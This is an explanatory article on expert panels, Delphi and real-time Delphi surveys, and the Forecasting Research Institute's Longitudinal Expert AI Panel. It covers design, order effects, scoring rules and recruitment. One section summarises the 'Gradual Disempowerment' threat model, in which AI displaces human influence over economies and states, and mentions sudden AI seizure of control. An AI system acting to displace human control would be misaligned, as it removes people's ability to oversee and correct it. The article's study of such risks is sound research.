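# Longitudinal Expert Panels and Real-Time Delphi for Tracking Slow AI-Driven Change

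## What is a longitudinal expert panel, and what is it for?

A longitudinal expert panel is a survey in which researchers ask the same experts the same questions at intervals of months or years and study how their answers change. Social scientists have long surveyed households this way to track changes in incomes and jobs. Panels of experts are rarer and usually concern the future. Researchers use them to learn what well-informed people expect, and when and how far they change their minds. In the study of artificial intelligence (AI), a current example is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

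Suppose an institute recruits 300 experts, including economists, machine-learning researchers and managers of large firms. Every October it asks them what share of US working hours involves AI assistance, and what they expect that share to be in the future. This is a typical subject for the method because work did not become "AI-assisted" on any particular day.

### Terms

One October's round of questions is a *wave*. If an economist answers 15% in 2026 and 22% in 2027, that seven-point change is a *revision*. A change in the panel's average or median answer between waves is also a revision.

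A panel's average answer can change even if none of its members change their answers. For example, if 300 experts give an average answer of 20%, and 60 who answered 4% drop out before the next wave, the average rises to 24% when the other 240 repeat their old answers. Analysts therefore look at *matched respondents*, the people who answered the same question in both waves being compared. Matching requires going back to the same people. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers that recontacted people who had answered a similar survey in 2016.

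Most repeated surveys of AI researchers are *repeated cross-sections*, which ask the same questions of a new sample each time. This is an advantage in a fast-growing field because each sample includes newcomers, whereas a panel recruited in 2026 gradually becomes less representative as new experts enter the field. The disadvantage is that one person's answers can't be compared across years, so nobody can tell whether the results changed because people changed their minds or because the sample was different.

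A question about the future can have a *fixed date*, such as "What share of working hours will AI assist in 2040?", or a *fixed horizon*, such as "What will the share be ten years from today?" An expert might believe that the share is 20% in 2026 and will grow by two points a year. Her answer to the ten-year question would rise from 40% in 2026 to 42% in 2027, even though her view had not changed. Her answer for 2040 would be 48% both times. A revised answer to a fixed-date question is therefore easier to read as a change of mind, though the date draws nearer with every wave and eventually arrives.

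Researchers usually summarize a panel's answers with the *median*, the middle answer when all are put in order, because one person who writes 100% barely moves it. A *quantile forecast* describes a single expert's uncertainty in a similar way. She might think there is a 25% chance that the 2040 share will fall below 35%, a 50% chance that it will fall below 48% and a 75% chance that it will fall below 60%. These three figures let researchers see when she becomes less sure, even if her middle figure doesn't change. To grade such forecasts against the outcome, they use a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives a forecaster the best expected score if she states exactly what she believes. Researchers can't grade the 2040 forecasts for many years, which is a large part of the reason for studying revisions in the meantime.

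### The Delphi: asking again to refine a judgement

Repeated questioning of experts began as a way of getting one good answer. In 1951 researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank founded to advise the US Air Force, wanted to know how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to do irreparable damage to the United States. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* describes how the mathematician Olaf Helmer and his colleague Norman Dalkey put the question to seven people: four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first, anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After more rounds of questionnaires, the range narrowed to between 167 and roughly 360.

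The Delphi technique is named after the Greek oracle. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described its purpose as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. Helmer also defended the approach on philosophical grounds. According to McKiernan's *Delphi Method*, he and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1959 that expert opinion is a legitimate source of data where a science has not yet found its laws.

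RAND's researchers kept the experts apart because they thought that in a room the loudest voice would win, and that people would cling to opinions they had already stated in front of their peers. Gordon's later handbook chapter, *The Delphi Method*, names anonymity and feedback as the two essential elements of a Delphi, and illustrates the procedure with a question about when the first crewed landing on Mars will happen. In the first round, each expert gives a date. In the second, the researchers show everyone the range, and those at the extremes reconsider and give their reasons; someone with a very late date might say that robots can do the job. In the third, everyone sees the reasons and may rebut them, and in the fourth, everyone makes a final estimate in light of the arguments. Later researchers moved the procedure online and replaced the rounds with a group summary that updates as each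 answer comes in. This variant is called real-time Delphi.

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) made the method famous. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. They sat on six panels, covering scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart. For many items, the experts estimated when an event would become as likely as not to have happened. The first set of answers on "reliable weather forecasts" had a median of 1975, with a quarter of the respondents expecting them before 1972 and a quarter after 1988.

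Gordon and Helmer measured agreement by the width of the middle half of the answers. For the questions they repeated, the typical width in the last round was about five-eighths of what it had been in the first. They also found that respondents disagreed more about events further in the future. For an event 20 years off, the middle half spanned about 20 years. Something similar probably holds for a question about AI in 2040. If so, part of any growing agreement among the 300 experts would come from the date getting closer.

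Experts can agree and still be wrong, and the record of the 1964 study is mixed. Gordon counts oral contraceptives, organ transplants and automated translation among its accurate forecasts, and controlled thermonuclear power and a crewed landing on Mars among its big misses. He also cautions that a Delphi's results do not predict how a larger population, or even another Delphi panel, would answer. In *Delphi Assessment*, published by RAND itself, Sackman (1974) judged the conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and recommended replacing it with more rigorous questionnaires.

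In their 1964 report, Gordon and Helmer regretted the two-month gaps between Delphi rounds, partly because people dropped out and partly because some experts may have changed their opinions simply as time passed and knowledge advanced. Changes of opinion over time are a problem for a Delphi, which aims to refine one judgement made at one time, but they are what a longitudinal panel is meant to capture.

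The 1964 study happens to contain a small longitudinal panel. In June 1963 and again in January 1964, the panel on war prevention estimated the probability of another major war within ten years. The median stayed at 10%, but the answers around it shifted downwards. Because the panel's membership had changed, Gordon and Helmer compared the estimates of the people who had answered both times. None of them had raised their estimate, and the median reduction was a fifth of the original estimate.

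It is harder to say what moved them. Gordon and Helmer mention the events of the intervening seven months without naming any, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty falls in that period. But the respondents had also spent part of those months proposing and rating 42 measures for preventing war, which could have made war look more preventable regardless of the news.

The two uses of repetition also call for different designs. Feedback is essential in a Delphi but risky in a longitudinal panel, because an expert who has seen the group's median may drift towards it, and her revision then reflects the group's opinion as well as changes in the world. A longitudinal panel also demands more stamina from its experts. McKiernan puts the usual limit of a Delphi at three rounds, after which participants run out of new ideas and get bored. An institute that wants to follow working hours until 2040 needs its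 experts to come back every October for more than a decade.

### Why gradual change invites a panel

Gordon and Helmer criticized their own questionnaires for sometimes asking for the date of an event that was "inherently a matter of gradual development". For instance, their automation panel estimated when managers would widely use automatic decision-making for industrial and national planning, and the median answer was 1979. It is hard to say whether that forecast came true, because the change didn't happen in any one year. The share of working hours that AI assists avoids this problem because it has a value every year, which experts can estimate without agreeing on a threshold.

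Slow changes like these deserve years of attention if their combined effect could be serious. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed argument that it could. Most accounts of catastrophic risk from AI involve a sudden event, such as a system seizing control, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence without one.

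Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. The first is that people deliberately control them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread them, so institutions that neglect people too badly tend to fail. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is a large part of why these systems serve human interests, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

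AI could gradually remove institutions' dependence on people. Firms that hand decisions to cheaper and faster machines outcompete firms that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival governments. This could happen without anyone intending it. As the state draws more of its revenue from AI profits and less from citizens' wages, it has less reason to heed citizens. People also can't rely on one institution to make up for changes in another. For example, if governments redistribute the wealth that AI creates, people come to depend on the state for income just as the state depends less on them.

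The awkward case for measurement is what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous, perhaps more so than ever, while their share of economic decisions shrinks. GDP growth looks excellent, so an official watching only the familiar indicators would see nothing wrong. Kulveit and colleagues warn in their conclusion that the harm may be hard to recognise in advance.

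Kulveit and colleagues list detecting and quantifying the process among the first tasks, but admit that this is difficult because many of the systems in question have no outside reference point. They propose new measures, such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the proportion of widely consumed culture created mainly by humans. Statistical agencies would need years to define and collect most of these, but experts can give rough estimates now and again next year. This gap suggests a use for a panel, though the paper itself recommends other forecasting tools, such as conditional prediction markets.

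*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is a mechanism-based critique of this scenario and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Its objection is that these gradual accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress alongside a gradual loss of human power. That assumption is fair to question, because if progress stalls, or if institutions adapt faster than Kulveit and colleagues expect, the loss of power need not continue. A ten-year series on working hours or corporate decisions would still be as useful to someone who doubts the whole scenario as to someone who fears it, because they expect different trends.

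### What the experts may know

Researchers use expert panels in the hope that people close to a diffuse change will notice it before official statistics do. A manager, for example, knows right away that her firm has stopped hiring junior analysts, and why. Kulveit and colleagues describe what they call anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and workers who expect a task to be automated stop investing in the skills for it well before any machine takes over. Employment figures would show little of this for a while, but the people making the decisions would know about it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers then checked and revised, that questioning the same panel repeatedly lets analysts follow individual updates and may help separate them from noise.

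The doubt about expert panels is that experts mostly report the mood of their field. The manager knows her own firm, but her estimate for the whole American workforce rests on much the same articles, product launches and conversations as everybody else's. McKiernan argues that even experts on Delphi panels struggle with major structural change, and that their foresight stays within their own specialism. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024), who surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting it, and that the answers are not a reliable guide to objective truth.

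The survey by Grace and colleagues also shows how hard it is to tell whether forecasts change because of mood or new knowledge. Its median date for high-level machine intelligence, roughly the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, was 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. They surveyed researchers in autumn 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters about AI safety. The new systems were real evidence that good forecasters would have considered, but the letters and headlines, which were weaker evidence, reached respondents in the same months. Surveying a fresh sample each time can't separate the two influences.

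A panel does somewhat better, because researchers can see who changed their estimates and ask why. Suppose all 300 experts raise their estimate of AI-assisted working hours by four points. If 200 of them cite the same news story, the institute has learned little more than it would have from one of them. If managers in insurance, logistics and law each describe a change in their own offices, the institute should give the same increase much more weight. This is a good reason for a longitudinal panel to collect experts' reasons along with their numbers, as a Delphi does.

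## How does a real-time Delphi work?

In a round-based Delphi, the researchers can't prepare the next questionnaire until every expert has answered the previous one. A real-time Delphi removes this wait.

People had been trying to speed up the feedback for decades. Gordon recounts that Murray Turoff experimented in the 1970s with linking experts through early computer networks. The Futures Group, which Gordon founded, had a device for meetings called the PC Voter. Each person got a small terminal with two knobs, one for an answer (such as the probability that limited weather control will be available by 2020) and one for their confidence in it. The computer gave less weight to less confident answers and showed the distribution on a screen. Everyone saw the group's view immediately without knowing who had given which answer, but they all had to attend the same meeting.

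### From the first visit to the closing date

Gordon and Pease's *RT Delphi* (2006) described a version for panels that never meet. Its example is a decision problem in which respondents prioritize strategies for dealing with terrorism by a single deranged individual. A grant from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) supported the work.

Suppose an institute uses the method to ask what share of US working hours AI will assist in 2040. An economist opens the online form and sees the median of the answers so far, say 40%, along with the number of people who have answered and the reasons they gave. She types in 70%. The server recalculates the median and shows the new figure to everyone who visits after her. Because 70% is further from the median than the limit the organisers chose, the form flags it and asks her to explain. In a round-based Delphi, she would get that request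 only with the next questionnaire.

When she comes back, a minute or a month later, she finds the same form with her 70% still in place. The median may have moved, and other people may have posted reasons she hadn't considered. She can change her answer as often as she likes until the closing date set by the organisers, when the answers on the server become the panel's result.

A real-time Delphi differs from a round-based one in that no facilitator controls when a participant moves to the next step, according to *BARD* (2020), a paper on a technique for helping groups of analysts reason together.

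In the original Delphi, the researchers rewrote the reasons for extreme answers before passing them on, so that a well-argued paragraph and a clumsy one carried the same weight. A real-time Delphi has no facilitator to do this, so participants usually read each other's comments as written. Steiner's *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis* describes a current platform, Durvey, on which participants may also be able to "like" comments, making the most popular arguments more prominent. This helps people find good arguments, but it also brings back some of the social influence that RAND's researchers had tried to keep out.

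Organisers also differ on when to reveal the group's answers. IZT's *Real-Time Delphi*, a method description from a German futures institute, describes a process in which everyone reads the others' assessments from the start. In the study reported in *Impact of the Digital Transformation* (2019), participants saw how they compared with the median only after giving their own first answer. Durvey lets researchers hide the results until a set number of people have responded. The timing strongly affects how much the result depends on who answers first.

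### What researchers have used it for

One of the first applications was a study of world energy up to 2020, carried out in 2005 and 2006 and funded by the Kuwait Petroleum Corporation and Dar Almashora Consulting. According to the Millennium Project's *Global Energy Scenarios 2020* (2012), the team read existing energy scenarios and chose four things to vary: technological breakthroughs, the influence of the environmental movement, economic growth, and war and terrorism. Experts rated possible developments on the real-time questionnaire. The team then wrote four draft scenarios from the results. In a second round, experts criticised these drafts rather than revising their ratings.

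Gordon (2007), in *Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study*, concluded that the method produced information as rich as a conventional Delphi's in much less time. He invented the method, so this isn't an independent assessment. A panel can also give many estimates and reasons and still be wrong about energy, so his conclusion doesn't show that the forecasts were accurate.

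The Millennium Project, the futures research organisation that Gordon co-founded, kept using the method. In 2009, during the financial crisis, it asked experts about possible elements of the next global economic system. *Regional Analysis*, a paper by one of the economists who took part, reports that the study covered 34 countries. For its 2012 State of the Future Index, the organisation asked for the best and worst values that 28 variables might reach in ten years, and for the probability and importance of 21 developments that could affect them (Foresight for Development, *Invitation to the 2012 Global SOFI Real-Time Delphi*, 2012).

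For its *Real-Time Delphi Study on the UN Foresight Elements in Our Common Agenda* (2022), The Millennium Project asked 189 professionals from 54 countries about proposals to strengthen foresight at the United Nations, such as a Futures Lab and a special envoy for future generations. They were overwhelmingly in favour, which is not very surprising from people who work in foresight. A real-time Delphi collects answers faster but doesn't change who is on the panel.

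Other real-time Delphi studies have been similar in size or more specialised. *The Millennium Project and beyond* mentions one on the future of logistics with more than 200 experts. The Society of Actuaries' *Real Time Delphi Study of Four Economic Variables* collected estimates for various future dates and the reasons for them, which is close to what a panel on AI and work would need. *Forecasting the future of smart hospitals* put 23 statements to its panel and used the real-time form because busy participants were expected to drop out if the first round or two brought no consensus.

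### Does it give the same results as rounds?

Gnatzy, Warth and colleagues (2011) made the first serious comparison of real-time and conventional Delphis in *Validating an innovative real-time Delphi approach*. They looked for three ways the real-time procedure might distort the results. An *initial condition effect* means the result depends on the first few answers. A *feedback effect* means people react differently to the group's summary depending on how they receive it. An *iteration effect* means answers converge differently when people can return at will instead of in fixed rounds. They found no significant differences between the data from the two methods.

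The weakness of this comparison is that the studies had different participants and took place at different times and places. If a real-time panel and a round-based panel behave alike, the method may make no difference, or differences between the groups may be hiding its effect. Failing to find a significant difference also doesn't show that the two forms are equivalent.

In *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*, Quirke, Battin and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 111 people to a real-time Delphi and 111 to a Delphi with three rounds. Their trial, called COHESION, concerned neonatal encephalopathy, a condition in which a newborn's brain does not work normally. Parents and caregivers, healthcare providers and researchers rated, on a nine-point scale, how important it is for every treatment trial to measure each of 92 possible outcomes, such as epilepsy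 or length of hospital stay.

| | Real-time | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 92 of 111 (83%) | 60 of 111 (54%) |
| Time open, including recruitment | 14 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Consensus to include | 65 outcomes | 50 outcomes |
| Consensus to exclude | 6 outcomes | 12 outcomes |
| No consensus | 21 outcomes | 30 outcomes |

(The paper's text gives 12 outcomes without consensus for the three-round group, but its outcome-by-outcome list gives 30, which is also the number needed to reach 92.)

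The difference in completion is the clearest result, and it matters for keeping a panel together. The comparison slightly overstates the gap, because finishing three rounds is more demanding than answering, seeing the feedback and reconsidering once. In the round-based group, 85% finished the first round, about the same share as completed the real-time survey, but 65% finished the second and 54% the third.

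The two groups reached the same verdict on 67 of the 92 outcomes. On the other 25, one group reached consensus and the other did not, so neither group included an outcome that the other excluded. The real-time group was more favourable to inclusion on 23 of those 25.

This difference is hard to interpret. The real-time procedure might make people more generous, or more critical participants might have been more likely to stay through all three rounds. Some of the difference may also be chance, because a verdict depends on whether 70% of participants give a high score, and in groups of this size a few people can change it. A trial with one group per method can't show how much two groups would have differed if both had used rounds. A third group repeating the three-round procedure would have helped a lot.

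Quirke and colleagues also conclude that the real-time group converged better, but their evidence is weaker than it sounds. The standard deviation of scores fell only slightly in the real-time group as a whole, from 1.92 to 1.87, which was not statistically significant. In the round-based group it fell from 2.17 to 2.08. The strong convergence, from 2.07 to 1.68, appears only among the real-time ratings that people chose to change. People who change an answer after seeing the group's are likely to move towards it, so this figure is little evidence of the method's effect on everybody else. The two forms differed by only about 0.05 of a point on the nine-point scale in how people reacted to feedback.

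*Management of plexiform neurofibromas in neurofibromatosis type 1*, a clinical consensus paper from 2026, describes the two forms as having comparable results, with the real-time version saving time and converging better. The claim about time is well supported. "Comparable" is fair if a researcher can accept a different result on about a quarter of the items. Neither comparison measured accuracy, because ratings of an outcome's importance can't be checked against a later event. Accuracy matters most for forecasts about AI, and these studies don't show which form is more accurate.

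### Why the order of answers matters

*BARD* lists anchoring on the earliest responses among the well-known problems of group work. A round-based Delphi avoids this in the first round because nobody sees anyone else's answer. *Protocol for the development of a core outcome set for neonatal sepsis* notes that in a real-time Delphi, participants see only the responses of people who have already taken part. If the median is shown from the start, the first person answers alone, the second sees a median based on one answer, and the hundredth sees a median based on 99.

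A small example shows how much this can matter. Five experts privately believe that AI will assist 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of working hours in 2040. Each answers once. Apart from the first, who sees nothing, each gives 60% weight to her private view and 40% to the median on the screen. If they happen to answer in ascending order, this is what happens:

| Private view | Median on display | Answer |
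|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 16 |
| 30 | 13 | 23.2 |
| 40 | 16 | 30.4 |
| 50 | 19.6 | 37.84 |

The third expert sees 13, the midpoint between 10 and 16, and answers 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 13 = 23.2, which is also the final median. If the same five people answer in descending order, the final median is 36.8. The median of their private views is 30 in both cases, but the order in which they answer changes the panel's published forecast by 13.6 points.

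In a round-based Delphi, the order in which experts answer has no effect. All five would give their private views in the first round and see a median of 30. If they then gave that median the same 40% weight, their answers would become 18, 24, 30, 36 and 42, and the median would stay at 30.

Return visits can remove most of the distortion caused by the order of answers. Suppose the five experts who answered in ascending order all return in the same order, and each again combines her private view with the displayed median. The median rises from 23.2 to 27.3, then to 28.9 after another set of visits. In the descending case, it falls from 36.8 to 32.7 and then to 31.1. Each full set of visits removes 60% of the remaining distance from 30, because the early experts can now react to the late ones.

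If few people return, the result depends on which ones do. When only the experts with private views of 10 and 20 come back, their answers rise to 15.3 and 21.3, but the median stays at 23.2. When only the expert with a private view of 30 comes back, the median rises to 27.3. The example also assumes that people go back to their private view and weigh everything afresh, which is optimistic because someone who finds her old answer filled in on the form may stay close to it.

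In COHESION, everyone had to rate an outcome before seeing how others had rated it. The order in which people answer can still affect the result, because the answers that count are the ones people leave after seeing the group's. If the five experts first enter their private views, then see the median with their own answer included and move the same 40% of the way towards it, the final median is 25.2 in ascending order and 34.8 in descending order. But the organisers also have the first answers, whose median is 30 whatever the order. They should keep and publish both sets.

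As another precaution, Quirke and colleagues recruited 17 people from the different groups before opening the real-time survey to everyone else. The first members of the public therefore saw the ratings of a small mixed panel instead of one person's opinion. The order of recruitment still made some difference. Among people who changed a score, the first recruit moved an estimated 78% of the way from her initial score to the group's final average, the middle recruit 89% and the last recruit practically the whole way. Part of this is probably mechanical. The last recruits saw a summary that was already close to final, so matching it took them almost all the way to the final average. An early recruit who matched the summary on the screen would have ended up somewhere else.

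The effect on the overall result was small because most scores didn't change. About 93% of the first 17 participants' scores stayed the same, as did 86% of everyone else's. This is reassuring about the order effect but a bit worrying about return visits. People may well hold firmer opinions about what matters for a sick baby than about working hours in 2040, so members of a forecasting panel could change their scores more in response to the median, which would make the order effect larger.

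### Keeping one open for years

A real-time Delphi design that works for 14 weeks has problems over several years. It may seem well suited to following a slow change because the institute could keep it open indefinitely. Experts would update their forecasts whenever they learned something, and the median would move with their opinions.

The first problem is that answers go out of date. This matters little in a short study, because the world changes little while it runs. But suppose that all 300 members of a panel forecast 40% in 2026, and that 100 of them return in 2028 and raise their forecast to 55%. The displayed median is still 40%, even though everyone who answered recently now forecasts 55%. The institute therefore has to record when each person answered and calculate the current median only from recent answers, such as those from the past year.

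A real-time Delphi also has to record when an expert reviews an old answer and decides to keep it. An unchanged 40% could mean that she has considered two years of evidence and still believes 40%, or that she has forgotten about the survey. Even in a study lasting a few months, Quirke and colleagues left participants with unchanged scores out of their analysis of order effects because most had not gone back to the rating. A time-stamped "still my view" button would be a simple fix.

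The second requirement is to store what each person saw. Steiner points out that experts who enter at different times respond to slightly different group results. Over several years, these differences could become large. To judge whether an expert who moves from 40% to 46% was drifting towards the group, researchers need a record of the median, the number of answers and the comments she saw at that moment. Better still, they could choose at random who sees the group's answers before updating and who sees them afterwards. If those who see the answers first move much more towards the median, the panel's apparent changes of mind are partly a response to the group's answers.

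The third requirement is reminders. The smart hospitals study sent several, each directing people to the parts of the survey with too few answers. COHESION emailed people to come back and see how the group's ratings had changed. Over several years, the timing of such emails would shape the data. If the institute writes to everyone each October, most answers will arrive then, as in a panel with annual waves. If it lets people return whenever they like, they will probably come after big news stories, and the record will contain too many answers from weeks of excitement. A reasonable compromise is to divide the panel at random into twelve groups and write to one each month. Every month then brings new answers from a comparable set of people, though each expert answers only once a year.

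The published examples do not follow one panel that keeps answering the same questions. The Millennium Project has the longest experience, and its annual *State of the Future* report goes back to 1997. It has also advertised an online version of the report, the Global Futures Intelligence System, as updated in real time, and counts some 4,500 participants over 18 years of research. But that is a total for many projects, not the size of one continuing panel. Its real-time Delphis of 2009, 2012 and 2022 were separate exercises on different subjects. The software has also changed. The Millennium Project lists Gordon's original website, the Global Futures Intelligence System and a platform called HalnyX, now in its second version. An institute that wanted a continuous record would have to transfer every old answer and display each time the software changed.

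Other long-running versions are proposals. The US Department of Defense wanted a method for forecasting technologies that might emerge within 10 to 20 years, and the resulting National Academies report, *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), presents forecasting as a continuing activity. Quirke and colleagues suggest using a real-time Delphi to review old lists of trial outcomes as medical evidence changes, which would mean reopening the survey from time to time. The Forecasting Research Institute wants answers from the same experts over several years and surveys its AI panel in waves.

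## How is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel built?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and surveys, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It plans to survey the panel about once a month for at least three years. One of its questions, similar to the working-hours example, is what share of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2025, 2027 and 2030. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030.

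LEAP members answer alone and can edit their answers only for a short time after a wave opens, so LEAP is not a Delphi. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the panel has no teams or discussion because debate had done little to settle disagreements in an earlier tournament on AI, nuclear and other risks.

### Who is on it

The institute wanted the people whom policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. It drew up lists for four groups:

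- **Computer scientists.** The 200 most-cited authors of AI papers since 2012, 100 highly cited authors at earlier stages of their careers, and lead authors of the best-reviewed papers at two major machine-learning conferences.
- **Economists.** Highly cited authors on AI, technology and growth, and members of the US Economic Experts Panel, a standing group of prominent economists.
- **Industry staff.** Contributors to models from 20 leading AI labs, and technical staff at AI companies that had raised at least $500 million.
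- **Policy researchers.** Five people picked at random from each of 62 think tanks or AI programmes within them.

It also invited the people on *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the most influential people in AI and sorted them into the same groups.

Too few people joined from these first lists, so the institute added more names, such as speakers and attendees at conferences on the economics of AI. It also asked the people it had invited to recommend others, including two they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. These recommendations led to 172 more invitations. Asking for people with different views was a sensible precaution against a like-minded panel.

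| Group | First list | Expanded list | Participants, by list | Participants, by current job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 76 |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 68 |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 76 |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 119 |
| Total | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 339 |

A participant here is someone who completed at least one of the first three surveys. The total of 339 is probably larger than 280 because it includes people who joined through recommendations. About 7% of the people on the expanded list took part, with rates of 11% for policy researchers and 3.5% for industry staff.

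None of LEAP's four groups is for people who run ordinary businesses, so a manager who sees hiring change at her insurance or logistics firm is included only if she qualifies some other way. The industry members come from companies that build AI, and 20 of the 76 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. They are well placed to see what the next models can do, but not how AI spreads through other workplaces. Several members also skip questions they have inside information about, so the panel sometimes lacks answers from the people who know most.

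Two other groups answer the same questions. The first is 60 *superforecasters*, people with a documented record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, out of 67 the institute invited. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The second is about 1,400 members of the US public, most of whom had put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier studies. They are probably more attentive than a typical opinion-poll sample, which makes them a more demanding comparison for the experts but less representative of public opinion.

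### What members answer each month

Each survey wave has five or six questions, usually on one theme. The first three waves covered headline predictions, AI in science, and adoption. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a fourth wave on how AI might speed up its own development. Later waves have covered robotics, geopolitics, the economy, and catastrophic risk.

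Some questions ask for the probability of an event, such as AI solving or substantially helping to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems (famous unsolved problems in mathematics) by 2040. Others ask for a quantity, usually as three quantiles. For work hours in 2030, the median expert gave 9%, 18% and 28% as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A few questions ask for a single number.

The quantiles let the institute separate two reasons for a wide spread of forecasts. Each expert may be unsure, or each may be fairly sure while they disagree with one another. The institute fits a probability distribution to each expert's three figures, pools the distributions, and splits the variance of the pool:

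total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means

Suppose two experts have means of 10% and 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of their own variances is 100. Their means lie 10 points either side of 20%, so the variance between them is also 100. Half of the total variance of 200 therefore comes from the experts' own uncertainty and half from their disagreement. LEAP's figures are close to this, with uncertainty accounting for 49% of the variation across its questions and 53% on work hours in 2030. In a repeated survey, the split could show experts growing surer of their own views without coming any closer to each other. The split depends on the shape of the fitted distributions, since three figures give little information about the extremes.

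Some questions are conditional. In Wave 9, the institute asked for forecasts under slow and under rapid AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress is slow, and $70 billion if it is rapid. This format is useful because two experts can give the same overall forecast for different reasons. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used AI scenarios in a separate survey and found that experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they held different views of what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about the speed of progress. However, at most one of the scenarios will come true, so the institute can never score the forecasts for the others.

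The survey form gives members background information and past figures where these exist. This saves them time but gives everyone the same starting point. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that it may make forecasts less independent. For the question on work hours, members saw a baseline of 2% from an early version of an economics paper. The revised version put the figure for November 2024 between 1.6% and 6.6%, and the institute now uses the midpoint, 4.1%. The 18% forecast is nine times the baseline members saw and a little over four times the revised one. If the institute repeats the question with the 4.1% baseline, part of any increase in the forecasts may be due to that change.

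Members also explain each forecast in writing. The experts' explanations average 92 words. The institute gives prizes for the best explanations, which human and AI judges choose. It keeps the judging criteria secret so that nobody can write to please the judges.

### Pay, time and prizes

An expert who completes twelve surveys in a year earns $2,000, or $166.67 per survey. Superforecasters earn half as much per survey, and members of the public earn $8. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, which is about $227 an hour. The actual rate is probably lower, because the timer stops whenever someone leaves the page, even to look something up. The median superforecaster spends 90 minutes. For comparison, the Pew Research Center aims for 10 to 15 minutes in its American Trends Panel, which surveys the US public.

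The institute also offers prizes for accuracy, based on proper scoring rules. Under the usual rule for quantiles, a forecaster's penalty for her 25th percentile is 0.75 for every point the outcome falls below her figure and 0.25 for every point above it. Suppose she believes there is a 25% chance that the outcome will be below 9%. Raising her figure slightly would give her a 75% chance of reducing her penalty by 0.25 per point and a 25% chance of increasing it by 0.75 per point. These changes cancel out on average, so she can't gain by moving away from 9%. For the median, the penalty is the same in both directions.

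This guarantee of honesty holds only if her reward rises in step with her score. If only the few best scorers win prizes, a bold forecast can give her a better chance of winning than an honest one, because a middling score wins nothing. Prizes also can't do much for questions about 2040 because the project lasts three years, so they mostly encourage care on near-term questions. The institute hopes to learn whether people who do well on those questions also have distinctive views about the long run. In the earlier tournament, researchers found no correlation between short-term accuracy and long-term beliefs.

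### How the institute decides what happened

The institute writes down in advance how it will settle each question, and members see these criteria when they forecast. For many questions it will use outside data, such as Our World in Data's series on private investment in AI. This works as long as the publisher keeps producing the series in the same way.

Strict criteria can still exclude events that seem closely related to the question. In Wave 9, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this didn't count because the models had already been released. That seems the right reading of the question, but a reader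 who sees only "not yet" in the record would miss an important government intervention.

Where no suitable statistic exists, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to use the panel's own later answers. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a Wave 8 question in which members gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, at some point before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on most tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

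To answer a question like this, an expert has to forecast her colleagues' opinions as well as the state of the technology. The result may depend on who is still on the panel, and a vote in the 2050s requires the panel to last until then. Readers also disputed whether answers to an early question of this type were probabilities, and the institute changed how it described them.

### Correcting for who joined

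People who agree to spend 44 minutes a month on AI forecasts may hold different views from those who decline. The institute compared its Wave 1 respondents with its first lists and found two large differences.

| | First lists | Respondents | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to Effective Altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
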